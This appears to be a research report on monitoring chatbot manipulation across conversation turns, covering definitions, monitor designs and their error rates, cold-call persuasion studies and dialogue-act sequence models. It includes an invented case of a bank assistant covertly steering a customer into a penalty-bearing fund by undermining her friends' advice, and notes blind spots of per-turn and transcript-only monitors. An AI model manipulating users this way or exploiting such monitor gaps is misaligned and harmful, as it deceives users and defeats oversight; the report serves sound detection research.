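# Detecting manipulation across conversation turns: sequence structure versus single responses

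## What is manipulation in a conversation, and what can a monitor look at?

Manipulation is covert influence that bypasses or interferes with a person's deliberation, in service of the influencer's goal. It concerns chatbot makers because chatbots give advice on matters such as jobs, sleeping tablets and savings. Most of this advice is not manipulative. To catch the advice that is, companies and researchers build monitors, which are programs that read conversations between a language model and its users and flag anything that looks wrong. A common design scores the model's replies one at a time. But a reply that looks acceptable by itself may be one step in a longer attempt to manipulate the user, so a monitor that reads the sequence of moves might catch more.

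This report is about models manipulating users. A related field studies multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user gradually coaxes a model into producing something it should refuse, and the two fields share much of their vocabulary.

### Four criteria

Definitions of manipulation differ mostly in which ingredients they require. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change a person when a shift in what that person believes or does raises the reward that the system's training or its operator set up. It has intent when it works towards the change rather than merely causing it. Covertness is the extent to which the person does not know how the system is changing them. Harm is whether the person ends up worse off. The paper proposes a definition based on behaviour,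 in which a system manipulates when it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, on purpose and covertly. Because of the "as if", one can apply the definition without first settling whether a language model has intentions.

Not everyone accepts these requirements. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whichever sell the most. The algorithm may well settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent, others hold that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and Michael Klenk says the fault is carelessness about whether an influence gives the person any real reasons. The requirement of covertness is also doubtful, because people commonly call nagging and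 guilt trips manipulative even though both are obvious. Working lists of tactics also include methods that are not very covert, such as guilt-tripping and peer pressure. Both are among the seven tactics that *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) took from the same encyclopedia entry for its dataset of simulated conversations.

One fix is to require only that the purpose be hidden. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, contrast an assistant's stated intent, such as helping or informing, with a hidden one, such as upselling. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also ties manipulation to an objective the user cannot see. This is probably the most useful definition for chatbots, since a user can read everything a chatbot writes without knowing what it is meant to achieve.

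Harm also needs splitting. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, separate process harm, which manipulation always does because it subverts a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which follows only if the attempt works and the change is bad for the person. (Whether tactics or effects should make a conversation count as manipulative is a matter of dispute.)

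### An invented conversation

Suppose a bank runs an assistant in its app and instructs it to favour the Harbour Income Fund, on which the bank earns a commission. Customers never see these instructions. The fund charges a penalty on withdrawals in the first five years. Ruth, who is 58, has £40,000 in an easy-access savings account.

In turn 1, Ruth writes that prices keep going up, that she lies awake worrying about it, and that she may need some of her savings within two years for her mother's care. The assistant replies in turn 2 that this sounds exhausting and that many people looking after a parent feel the same. In turn 3, Ruth thanks it and says she has never been good with money. The assistant asks in turn 4 whether it would be fair to say that keeping her family secure matters most to her. She says in turn 5 that this is exactly right, but that her two closest friends keep telling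 her to leave the savings where they are. In turn 6, the assistant says that friends mean well but tend to go by their own experience, and may not know her whole situation. Ruth says in turn 7 that this is probably true and asks what she should do. In turn 8, the assistant answers that, since her family's security comes first, the Harbour Income Fund deserves a serious look, and it offers to help her open an account today.

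Each of the assistant's turns is hard to fault on its own. Turn 2 is kind, turn 4 is a question that a good financial adviser might ask, turn 6 may even be true, and turn 8 answers a direct request. The scenario is close to ones that researchers use. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, participants could ask the chatbot questions such as "Should I start investing?", and there was sometimes a hidden commercial incentive behind its answers. In a sample dialogue from Contro and colleagues, an assistant sells a premium version of meeting software. It first agrees that meetings are hard to keep on track, and several turns later it hints that the user may look like a mediocre leader without the upgrade. The user, who was managing fine at first, agrees to upgrade.

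All four criteria apply to Ruth's case. The commission is the incentive, the instructions stand in for intent, she does not know why the assistant is steering the conversation toward the fund, and the penalty will harm her when her mother needs care. If the assistant told her that the bank earns a commission and that the money is hard to withdraw for five years, and then still argued for the fund, that would be open persuasion, because she could weigh the argument knowing who gains from it. If the assistant had no stake in the matter and simply confused the fund with an easy-access one, Ruth would lose the same money, but because of a mistake.

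The error and the manipulation could produce the same eight turns, word for word, and the transcript does not include the commission. Experimenters know which conversations contain a hidden goal because they plant it themselves, as Akbulut and colleagues did through the model's instructions. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) also let their judges read the model's private reasoning along with its replies. A monitor of any design that has only the conversation must infer the purpose from it.

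### Five kinds of monitor

Designs differ in what they take in before they give a score, and in whether rearranging the same turns could change the result.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it returns | Can a new order change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn classifier | One response | A score for that response | No |
| Context-aware turn classifier | One response and some earlier turns | A score for that response | Possibly |
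| Count-based monitor | Scores or labels of the turns | A total or an average | No |
| Sequence model | The turns, or their labels, in order | A score for the conversation so far | Yes, by definition |
| Whole-transcript judge | The full conversation | One verdict | Unknown until someone tests it |

A per-turn classifier takes little compute, can act before a reply reaches the user, and identifies a particular message. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used safety classifiers, score messages individually, according to *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026). A classifier that sees only turn 6 has to decide whether a mild remark about friends is manipulative. One of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for is raising doubt about what the people and institutions around a user tell them, and turn 6 is a borderline example. Yet in their synthetic dialogues, this cue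 was relatively more prominent when the model was only helping a simulated user decide, with no instruction to steer them (though cues of any kind were rare there, at 1.9% of responses). Their language-model judge, which labels responses one by one, reached an accuracy of 0.948 on clear examples but only 0.573 on a set made up largely of borderline ones.

A context-aware turn classifier scores turn 8 with turn 1 in view, so it can connect the recommendation with a customer who may need her money within two years. How much context to give it is a practical choice. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which deals with mental-health conversations, paired each chatbot reply with the user message just before it (an adjacency pair, in conversation analysis) and had a model score every pair independently. The paper concedes that such scores cannot capture how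 earlier talk changes the meaning of a later exchange. It proposes rescoring each exchange together with everything before it, but the amount of reading grows quickly as conversations get longer. Ruth's four exchanges would require reading ten exchanges in all, counting repeats, and a conversation of fifty would require reading 1,275.

A count-based monitor adds up the scores of individual turns. Suppose a classifier gives the assistant's four turns scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30. A monitor that raises an alarm when a single turn reaches 0.5 would not flag the conversation, but one that raises an alarm when the sum reaches 0.75 would, since the total is 0.80. Summing may be enough, since in the mental-health study the average of the separate scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. But the sum cannot distinguish Ruth's conversation from one in which the assistant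 names the fund at the outset, because she asked for a product, and the remark about friends, the question about her family and the sympathy all come afterwards. Neighbouring turns are also not independent, as *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* stresses, so four raised scores in a row may reflect a single fact, such as the topic being money, counted four times.

A sequence model would treat those two conversations differently because it can detect that the doubt about Ruth's friends came after she had agreed to a general value and before the recommendation that relied on it. Conversation analysts call this sort of groundwork a pre-expansion. Contro and colleagues built a detector of this kind, in which one network turns each sentence into a list of numbers and a second processes those lists in order, forwards and backwards. What a sequence model misses depends on its input. If it receives only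 labels such as "reassures" or "advises", it can't distinguish a flat lie in turn 8 from sound advice. Decent advisers also start with sympathy and end with advice, as happened in Ruth's conversation, so that order alone doesn't show manipulation.

The whole-transcript judge reads all eight turns. Yue and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, to score dialogues of four exchanges from 0 to 10 on each of fifteen manipulation strategies. Such a judge could base its verdict on the early mention of Ruth's mother's care, the accumulation of small signs, or the order of the moves, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. If the judge runs only after the conversation ends, Ruth may already have opened the account, but an operator could also run it on the conversation so far.

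The phrase "multi-turn detection" can refer to any of these designs except the per-turn classifier. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), from a neighbouring field, uses it for both a single label on a finished conversation and a running risk score at each turn. This ambiguity matters when a multi-turn detector beats a per-turn one. The multi-turn detector may have done better because a fact in turn 1 changes how turn 8 looks, because it combined weak signs from several turns, or because it used the order of the turns. Only the last would show that sequence structure helps. One way to check is a shuffle test, which gives the detector the same turns in random order to see whether its accuracy falls.

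### Measuring a detector

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of manipulative conversations that set off an alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that set off an alarm.

Contro and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given whole transcripts, judged whether a conversation was manipulative with a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.91. Their own network, which uses the order of the turns, got 0.79, 0.83 and 0.81. Going by the reported counts and annotation rates, roughly two thirds of the conversations in the dataset were manipulative, so a detector that flagged every conversation would already have an F1 of about 0.80.

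Manipulation is presumably rare in real traffic. If one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, a monitor with a recall of 0.96 and a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch 96 of the 100 manipulative conversations in a sample of 100,000. It would also flag 4,995 harmless ones, so about one alarm in fifty would be right. Contro and colleagues likewise warn that false positives from their detectors would far outnumber true ones at high volume.

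Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per reply or per conversation. If a per-turn classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of conversations with twenty harmless replies. The share is somewhat lower if the errors cluster. A fair comparison with a sequence model must hold both to the same false-alarm rate per conversation.

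## How do people build influence across several turns of talk?

Reading the order of moves in a conversation can help a monitor only if that order is meaningful. Conversation analysts have studied it since the 1960s by closely examining how one turn of talk shapes the next. Some have studied sales calls, in which the caller needs agreement from someone who didn't ask to be called.

### How conversation analysis works

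Conversation analysts use recordings of talk that would have happened anyway, rather than interviews, questionnaires or role-play. They transcribe the recordings in great detail, timing silences to the tenth of a second and marking in-breaths, stress, changes of pitch and the exact point at which one speaker starts talking over another. They then collect every stretch of talk in which people do the same thing, such as arranging a meeting, and compare the cases until they can describe how people usually do it. Cases that don't fit the pattern are useful too. For example, if people seem to discuss dates only after agreeing to meet, an analyst will want to know what happens when the agreement was half-hearted.

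Analysts judge what a turn does by how the other person treats it. If a guest says the room is cold, the host shuts the window, and the guest says thanks, both have treated the remark as a request, whatever the guest had in mind. Analysts avoid guessing at intentions beyond this, which makes their findings easier to check against a transcript. But it also means they can describe how influence works without determining whether it is manipulation, because that depends on a hidden purpose.

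### Pairs and expansions

The basic unit is the adjacency pair, two linked actions by different speakers, such as a question and an answer or an offer and a refusal. The first part makes a second part due, and people notice if it doesn't come. Analysts call this expectation conditional relevance. Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence organization*, describe a boy in Taiwan who asks his mother to save him the last of the milk. When she says nothing, he asks her at least not to give it to his sister. She still says nothing, so he adds a phrase Mandarin speakers use to press for a reply, and she agrees. His persistence is evidence that an answer was due. The expectation is a social norm, not a statistical rule, although counts confirm that the two parts usually occur together.

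Many first parts allow both preferred and dispreferred responses. A preferred response carries the action forward, for example by granting a request, and people tend to give it promptly and plainly. A dispreferred response usually comes late and with extra words. "Preferred" refers to this difference in form, not to what the speaker wants. In one sales call, the caller asks a receptionist for the business manager's name. The receptionist waits 0.7 seconds, starts and abandons a word or two, says "well", and then explains that there would be no point because the manager couldn't tell the caller anything different. This difference matters for persuasion because saying no takes more work than saying yes.

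Speakers can add further pairs to a basic pair in three places. A pre-expansion comes before the basic pair. In the recordings, a student named Mark asks another, Owen, whether he has a games console and, when Owen says yes, suggests that he bring it over some time. If Owen had said no, Mark could have dropped the idea without Owen having to refuse. An insert expansion comes between the two parts of the pair, as when a card player, told to put down a double, first checks which one her partner wants. A post-expansion follows the second part. It may be as short as an "oh" that registers the answer, or it may challenge the answer and reopen the matter.

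Schegloff, a founder of the field, worked out this scheme from English. Kendrick and colleagues looked for it in video recordings of family and friends speaking twelve languages from eleven language families, including Tzeltal in Mexico, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. To count a type of expansion as present in a language, they required three clear examples, or one for the rarest type. All twelve languages had expansions in all three positions, and four of the six finer types occurred in all twelve. The kind of pre-expansion that Mark used was missing from the recordings of one language, Cha'palaa in Ecuador. Inserts that help a person choose a response, like the card player's, were missing from the recordings of three languages.

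So the basic forms are probably available to speakers of any language, though three examples show that a form exists and give little evidence of how often people use it. How people use it can also differ. Tzeltal hosts must offer food to anyone who comes in, and guests routinely turn down the invitation to enter several times before they accept. A monitor that flagged repeated offers after a refusal as a sign of pressure would misclassify those visits.

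### Winning agreement before saying what it is for

*Persuasive conduct* (Huma, Stokoe and Sikveland, 2018) gives the fullest account of persuasion in these terms. It examines 153 "cold" calls in which salespeople tried to get meetings with prospective clients. The salespeople used two sets of practices. They prepared for the request by getting the prospect's agreement without disclosing where it led, and they made the meeting sound so small that there was little to refuse. Most of the detail below comes from Huma's doctoral thesis on 150 calls, *The interactional organisation of initial business-to-business sales calls with prospective clients* (2018), and from a 2020 paper by the same three researchers. The studies draw largely on the same recordings, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Three British companies that sell office equipment supplied the calls, and nine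 salespeople made them.

An ordinary call of this kind starts with what Huma calls a preamble. A woman selling telephone systems reminds Mr Gupta that they have already discussed his company's old phones, that he asked her for some details, and that he was going to talk to a senior colleague. He says "Yeah". By confirming these facts, he also accepts the implication that they are partway through a piece of business and that a visit is the natural next step.

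Huma distinguishes the preamble from the usual pre-expansion. Mark asked about the console to check whether his request had any chance, and Owen could probably tell that a request was coming. A preamble hides the coming request and creates the conditions for a yes instead of testing for them. The concealment may matter more, because a person who can see a request coming can head it off early, and pre-expansions exist partly to allow this.

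Loughborough University's *Tricks cold callers use to keep you hanging on* (2018), a summary of the research, lists three common tactics for the preamble: getting the prospect to accept that a meeting would be useful before suggesting one, answering objections before the prospect raises them, and presenting the meeting as well timed because of the prospect's current contract. In a call to a school, for example, the salesperson asks whether the administrator has just made an appointment with one other supplier. Once the administrator confirms this, the salesperson can suggest that a visit from her own firm would be timely.

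Next, Mr Gupta's caller asks whether they can come and "have a chat" about his phones and see how they could help. Salespeople in these calls avoid words such as "pitch" or "presentation". Mr Gupta doesn't reply immediately, so the caller adds a time, next month or the end of this one. Huma, Stokoe and Sikveland (2020) point out in *Putting persuasion (back) in its interactional context* that a bare no at this stage would sound like a no to the dates. Mr Gupta would have to say more to turn down the meeting itself. He agrees, and she proposes the third week of January.

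A salesperson who proposes a date assumes that the prospect has agreed to meet. In the call to the school, the administrator answers the request for a meeting with "Possibly" and adds that she has plenty of time. The salesperson does not propose a date, and the call ends without a meeting. Hedged answers regularly had this effect.

### Getting a yes without asking for one

Talking about dates can imply that both sides have already agreed to meet, so some salespeople started discussing dates early, without first getting that agreement.

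In a sales call to a hotel, the salesman recalls an earlier chat and mentions that his firm works with many hotels. Without pausing, he says he just wanted to "tee up a time" for one of his experts to "pop down", a statement that calls for an answer less strongly than a question would. He then takes an audible breath, which signals that he hasn't finished, and starts asking whether the prospect has a date in mind. The prospect's "Okay" overlaps with the start of that question. By the time the prospect has a proper turn, only the date is left to discuss, and he suggests next Tuesday.

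Another salesperson tells a prospect named Walter that his colleague Eva advised her to schedule a meeting with him, then immediately asks whether he is free in December or January. Walter replies that January is more likely because he will be on holiday for much of December. A third salesperson asks to "reschedule" a meeting with Jim Cross, which implies that the prospect agreed to the meeting long ago. The prospect replies that they would like it a little sooner.

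None of the three explicitly agreed to a meeting, and nobody stopped them from objecting. But to object, each would have had to go back and dispute something the salesperson had treated as settled, which is more awkward than naming a month. It is also unclear whether the salespeople were telling the truth. Huma and her colleagues say they cannot tell whether the meeting with Jim Cross had ever been arranged, and that their analysis does not depend on it. A monitor with only the transcript would have no more information, and the answer might matter a good deal for monitoring.

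It is harder to say how well these practices work. Huma and colleagues report that prospects refused open requests more readily, but give no counts. According to Huma, salespeople trained on the findings said their appointment rates had doubled. This is encouraging for the analysis, but the rates are self-reported. She also cites an industry figure of about three appointments per hundred cold calls, so most people who get such a call evidently refuse.

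### Blocks and stalls

*Resistance in business-to-business “cold” sales calls* (2023), a later study by Huma and Stokoe of 159 calls, identifies two ways prospects resist. They block by trying to end the matter, or stall by putting it off, for instance by asking for an email instead of a visit.

The receptionist who wouldn't give the manager's name was blocking. The question was trivial taken alone, and the saleswoman asked it as if it were routine, but the receptionist refused because of what it was leading to. When prospects block, they regularly treat an innocent-looking question as a step towards a sale and turn down the sale. They are doing what a sequence monitor is supposed to do, but with the advantage of knowing roughly what a stranger who asks about their photocopiers wants.

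Huma's thesis describes four ways salespeople respond to a prospect's block, including challenging it. When a head teacher says his school has a long contract for its copiers, the caller points out that he will want prices when it expires, and the call ends soon afterwards. Another response is to give contrary examples. A woman selling advertising in school leaflets does this when the owner of a window company tells her that windows and education don't mix, and he thanks her for her time. Repeating the offer in a new form can work better. One caller agrees with everything the prospect has said, then describes his service again as if it were something different. After two seconds of silence, the prospect says "Go on."

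The remaining option is to work around the block, and one sales call shows how a person who has refused can end up accepting. The prospect says there would be no point in meeting him, because he couldn't judge whether the service was any use to his company. Without arguing, the salesman asks what the company spends each year on phone lines, calls and mobiles. The prospect doesn't know, but when asked whether a finance director would, he says he is sure of it. The salesman then asks whether they could bring the finance director to the meeting as well, and the prospect says "Possibly". The salesman's question reintroduces the meeting the prospect has just turned down, after the prospect's own answer has dealt with his reason for refusing it.

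The prospect then stalls, asking the salesman to ring back at the end of the following week, once he has spoken to his managing director. The salesman offers to send a provisional calendar invitation in the meantime, which they can move if necessary. Now the prospect has to act if he doesn't want the meeting. By the end of the call the salesman has his appointment. His questions about spending and the finance director would each look harmless in any transcript.

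Persuasion can turn a no into a yes, which is what most people picture, and Huma and colleagues mention first calls to mediation services as another setting where this happens. But they stress that persuasion in their sales calls mostly dealt with resistance that had not yet appeared. When this kind of persuasion succeeds, the transcript may contain no objection and no visible change of mind.

### Ruth's conversation in these terms

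The invented conversation about the Harbour Income Fund uses several of the same moves.

| Turn | What it does | In the terms of conversation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth | Describes her worries | A first part that invites sympathy or help |
| 2. Assistant | Sympathises | The preferred second part |
| 3. Ruth | Thanks it and says she is bad with money | A post-expansion, with a new opening for help |
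| 4. Assistant | Asks whether her family's security matters most | The first part of a preamble |
| 5. Ruth | Agrees, then reports her friends' advice | A preferred second part, plus the makings of a block |
| 6. Assistant | Questions how much her friends know | A counter to an objection, before any proposal |
| 7. Ruth | Concedes, and asks what to do | A second part, then a request for advice |
| 8. Assistant | Recommends the fund and offers to open an account | The advice she asked for, then an offer |

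Turn 4 is a preamble in Huma's sense because it gives no hint of the fund and supplies the premise that turn 8 relies on. Turn 6 matches the tactic of answering objections early. It also makes it harder for Ruth to stall in the most natural way, by saying she would like to talk it over with her friends.

The main difference from the cold calls is that Ruth asks for advice. The assistant owes her an answer and gives its recommendation as that answer, whereas a salesperson has to find an excuse to make a request. Ruth also has a clear chance to refuse, because turn 8 ends with an offer. If the assistant had instead asked whether she would like to move £20,000 or the whole £40,000, it would have been closer to the salesman who asked the hotel for a date.

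### From sales calls to detectors

Much of this supports reading more than one turn. Huma and colleagues argue that in many cases "there is no single persuasive message as such". Asking someone which date they are free is routine after they have agreed to meet but presumptuous before. The wording can be identical in both cases, so a per-turn classifier has no basis for distinguishing them.

This does not show that a monitor needs to track order. Walter's call contains a question about dates but no acceptance, which a count-based monitor with suitable labels could detect. A context-aware turn classifier could also check earlier turns for an acceptance and find none. Order is essential only when the acceptance occurs but comes too late, as it arguably did at the hotel. Even there, the evidence is an "Okay" that overlaps with the next question, so a transcript without timings would show the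 request, acceptance and choice of date in the usual order.

The calls give a stronger reason to read both sides of the conversation. Mr Gupta and the school administrator differed in their answers, "yeah we can do that" in one case and "Possibly" in the other, and each salesperson acted on the answer. A monitor that scores only the assistant's turns cannot detect whether the assistant went ahead after a clear yes, a hedge or no answer at all. Pairing each reply with the message before it, as the mental-health study described earlier did, recovers some of this information. But neighbouring messages are not always an adjacency pair in the analysts' sense, because an insert expansion can put several turns between a question and its answer.

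A more serious difficulty is that these practices are ordinary. Huma and colleagues hold that persuasion uses the same practices as any other conversation, but uses them to limit the other person's opportunities to resist. People ask whether a friend is free on Saturday before inviting her to dinner, and a detector that looked for groundwork would wrongly flag the question. The salespeople also weren't clearly manipulating anyone by the definition used here. They often concealed the next step, but the people they called could generally tell that they were selling something.

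Conversation analysis also provides no error rates, though it can establish that a practice exists and explain how it works. Huma found only "a few cases" in which salespeople got a meeting without asking for one, and presents three of them. She does not report how often the same moves failed, or how often they appeared in calls with people who were glad of the meeting. Anyone building a detector would need both numbers, from conversations labelled by people who did not know the outcome.

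Kendrick and colleagues expect their findings to hold for informal conversation but not for courtrooms, classrooms or press interviews, which have their own rules. Typed conversation with a chatbot has its own rules too. A chatbot can't take a breath to hold the floor or talk over a reply, and the user gets a turn after every message. Hesitation is also harder to detect in a chat log, where a gap of four minutes may mean that the user stepped away, than on the telephone, where a silence of 0.7 seconds suggests that a refusal is coming.

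A chatbot can fit most of the salesperson's sequence into one long reply, without any of the prospect's turns. It may sympathise with Ruth, tell her that her family's security obviously comes first, explain why friends are poor judges of such things, recommend the fund and ask how much she would like to move. A per-turn classifier would process all of this, but a sequence model that gave each message one label would capture less unless it first divided the message into separate acts.

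In Huma's recordings, salespeople got meetings without asking for them only when they could refer to earlier contact with the prospect or the company. An assistant that remembers previous conversations can use earlier contact in the same way, by writing "as you decided last week", and a monitor that reads only today's transcript cannot check whether the user decided anything.

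## How can a conversation be modelled as a sequence of acts?

Huma's recordings show that a yes early in a call can set up a request later on, but not how often this happens. To measure that, a researcher has to label every utterance from a fixed list of dialogue acts, such as asking, agreeing or apologising, and then count which acts follow which. The best-known model of this kind comes from Stolcke, Ries and colleagues (2000), in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*. They hoped that knowing the likely act would help a computer recognise the words of a telephone call, but it only cut the share of wrong words from 41.2% to 40.9%. They also measured how much the order and the frequency of acts each help in labelling them.

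### Labelling the calls

The calls come from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which pairs of strangers chatted about a topic of general interest. Over three months in 1997, eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 of these calls, containing 205,000 utterances. An utterance here is roughly a sentence, so one turn can contain several. Other researchers had already marked the boundaries between utterances by hand. The students worked from transcripts and took about half an hour per call.

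The students used about 50 basic tags in some 220 combinations. The researchers merged these into 42 labels so that labellers would agree more often and each label would have enough examples. The labels still vary widely in frequency. Statements make up 36% of utterances, backchannels such as "uh-huh" 19%, opinions 13%, and offers and commitments together 0.1%.

Labellers agreed on 84% of utterances. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who both choose "statement" a third of the time will often match. The usual correction is kappa, which divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Chance agreement here was about 20%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.80. A kappa of 0 means labellers agreed no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

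### Building the model

The model's task is to find the most probable sequence of acts, U, given the evidence, E, which here is the words of the call. Bayes' rule splits this into parts that are easier to estimate:

P(U | E) = P(U) × P(E | U) / P(E)

P(U) is the probability of a sequence of acts without considering the words. P(E | U) is the probability of the words given those acts. P(E) is the same for every candidate sequence, so the most probable sequence is the one that maximises P(U) × P(E | U).

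Nobody could estimate either term by counting whole conversations. A stretch of just eight utterances has nearly ten trillion possible label sequences, and almost none of them will occur in the data. Stolcke and colleagues therefore made two simplifying assumptions. One is that the words of an utterance depend only on its own act, so that the likelihood is a product with one factor per utterance:

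P(E | U) = P(E₁ | U₁) × P(E₂ | U₂) × … × P(Eₙ | Uₙ)

They estimated these factors by pooling all the training utterances with the same label and building a small language model for each of the 42 acts. Each model predicts a word from the two words before it. The assumption that an utterance's words depend only on its own act is strictly false, since people reuse each other's words and an answer depends partly on its question. The researchers accepted this assumption because they expected the error to be small.

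The other simplification is the Markov assumption, which says that an act depends only on a fixed number of acts just before it. If that number is one, the probability of the whole sequence is:

P(U) = P(U₁) × P(U₂ | U₁) × … × P(Uₙ | Uₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is a transition probability, the probability that one act follows another. Transition probabilities are easy to estimate from labelled calls, with a small adjustment so that pairs of acts missing from the training data don't get a probability of zero. The result is a hidden Markov model in which the acts are the states and the utterances are the observations. The states are hidden because a transcript contains only words.

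The word "yeah" can be a backchannel or a yes answer, and in this example the previous act determines which scores higher. In the Switchboard data, a backchannel follows 26% of statements, and 34% of backchannels are the word "yeah". Suppose also, with invented figures, that 60% of yes answers are "yeah", that a yes answer follows only 0.5% of statements, and that a backchannel follows 1% of yes-no questions. After a statement, a backchannel scores 0.26 × 0.34, or 0.088, and a yes answer scores 0.003. After a yes-no question, which has a 30% chance of getting a yes answer, the yes answer scores 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.18, and the backchannel scores 0.003.

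Two standard algorithms can label utterances using such a model. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of acts for the whole conversation. It goes through the utterances in order and, for each act the current utterance might be, keeps only the most probable sequence ending in that act, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. The forward-backward algorithm instead computes the probability of each act for each utterance by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that have that act in that position.

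Viterbi and forward-backward decoding can disagree. For example, a model might allow only three labellings of a pair of utterances: statement then backchannel, with probability 0.4; opinion then agreement, with probability 0.3; and opinion then appreciation, also with probability 0.3. Viterbi returns the most probable pair, statement then backchannel. Forward-backward labels the first utterance an opinion, which has a total probability of 0.6, and the second a backchannel, although that combination has zero probability. Forward-backward still gets more individual labels right on average, by up to one percentage point in these experiments, so the researchers used it throughout. It would also suit a monitor that needs a measure of how uncertain each label is.

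Both algorithms normally use later utterances as well as earlier ones. If someone replies "yes", the previous sentence was probably a question, even if it was worded as a statement. A monitor that has to act before a chatbot's reply reaches the user can't wait for later utterances, but the same model can also work from the earlier ones alone.

### How much does order add?

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next act are. A perplexity of 8 means that the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely acts. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the acts that occurred. If the model assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive acts, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

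Stolcke and colleagues trained their model on 1,115 calls and tested its labels on 19 others.

| What the model knows about acts | Perplexity | Perplexity if it also knows who is speaking | Accuracy of labels from transcribed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all 42 equally likely) | 42 | 42 | 54.3% |
| How common each act is | 11.0 | 9.0 | 68.2% |
| Also the previous act | 7.9 | 5.1 | 70.6% |
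| Also the act before that | 7.5 | 4.8 | 71.0% |

A model that uses only how often each act occurs lowers perplexity from 42 to 11.0. Adding the previous act lowers it to 7.9, so local order helps prediction, but adding the act before that helps very little. When the model is also given the speaker, the previous act cuts perplexity by 43% instead of 28%, because replies come from the other person. Chat logs always record who wrote what, so a monitor would have this information.

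The order of acts accounted for only a small part of the tagger's gain in accuracy. Of the 16.7 percentage points it gained over using words alone, 13.9 came from how often each act occurs, 2.4 from the previous act and 0.4 from the act before that.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of order. The 54.3% figure comes from a tagger that assumes an apology is as likely as a statement. Nobody would assume this in practice, so part of the gain from adding frequencies comes from correcting a bad starting point. The words also provide much of the information that the previous act would, so order can only help when the words leave the act unclear. For example, 88.4% of utterances that begin "do you" are yes-no questions, whatever came before them.

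The transition probabilities match what conversation analysts would expect from adjacency pairs. After a yes-no question, the next utterance was a yes answer 30% of the time and a no answer 14% of the time. Agreement followed 23% of commands. Stolcke and colleagues take the gap between yes and no as confirmation that no is the dispreferred answer. But "dispreferred" describes how people deliver an answer, not how often they give it, and yes may be more common because people ask more questions to which the answer is yes.

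These percentages may seem low, since a question is supposed to call for an answer. One reason is that the model counts utterances, not turns. In a sample transcript, one speaker asks whether the other is in college and starts a second question before the other can say "Yeah", so the act that follows the question is an abandoned utterance. Another reason is that some replies to questions are labelled as statements rather than answers, such as "N C State" when the same speaker later asks which university it is.

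The researchers also looked for patterns over longer distances. They raised the probability of acts that had already occurred in the call, in case people repeat themselves, and they tried a model that included acts within a wider window. Neither helped enough to be worthwhile. They suggest that acts may not depend on acts further back, or that there may have been too little data. The second explanation is quite plausible, because 42 acts allow 74,088 different sequences of three, and the model had 198,000 training utterances, most of them statements, backchannels and opinions.

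They add that more structured tasks might be different. This matters for manipulation because a salesperson, unlike strangers chatting on the telephone, has a plan for how the conversation should end, and so in effect does an assistant with hidden instructions. In Ruth's conversation, the recommendation in turn 8 relies on what she agreed to in turn 5, so a model that uses only the previous one or two acts would miss the connection.

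### Later taggers

Neural networks later raised labelling accuracy on Switchboard from 71% to more than 80%, and some of these studies tested the effect of order separately. *Dialogue Act Sequence Labeling using Hierarchical encoder with CRF* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) uses a recurrent network, which processes utterances in order and carries information forward. The paper adds a conditional random field, a top layer that scores whole sequences of labels partly by using a table of which label tends to follow which. This table does much the same job as the transition probabilities in a hidden Markov model.

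The full system reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 74.1% without the conditional random field. Modelling the order of labels therefore added about five points, twice as much as in the older model. But when the network processed each utterance in isolation, the conditional random field added only half a point. Extra information from the previous three, five or ten utterances slightly lowered accuracy.

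The best system in *A Dual-Attention Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Network for Dialogue Act Classification* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reached 82.3%, close to the 84% at which human labellers agree. The conditional random field, with its table of transitions, improved the result by two to three points. Information about the topic of each utterance, inferred by a separate program, improved it more, by three to four points.

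*The Influence of Context on Dialogue Act Recognition* (2015) also found that most of the benefit of context came from the preceding segment. Adding that segment's label raised accuracy from 73.7% to 78.2%, while labels from further back added less than a point. In *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, language models that read five preceding turns instead of one were five to ten points better at predicting which backchannel a listener would use. Those models received the words and sound of the conversation rather than labels, so distant turns may matter through details that act labels omit.

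Small differences between papers' results mean little here. *On the Effects of Using word2vec Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) notes that researchers merge the original tags in different ways, most often into 41, 42 or 44 labels. Kumar and colleagues found that a competing result of 80.1% came from accidental use of a non-standard test set.

### Language models as taggers

All these systems learned from thousands of labelled utterances, and no corpus like Switchboard exists for manipulative chatbots. A large language model can label acts from a list of definitions and perhaps a few examples, so trying a new set of labels would take much less work.

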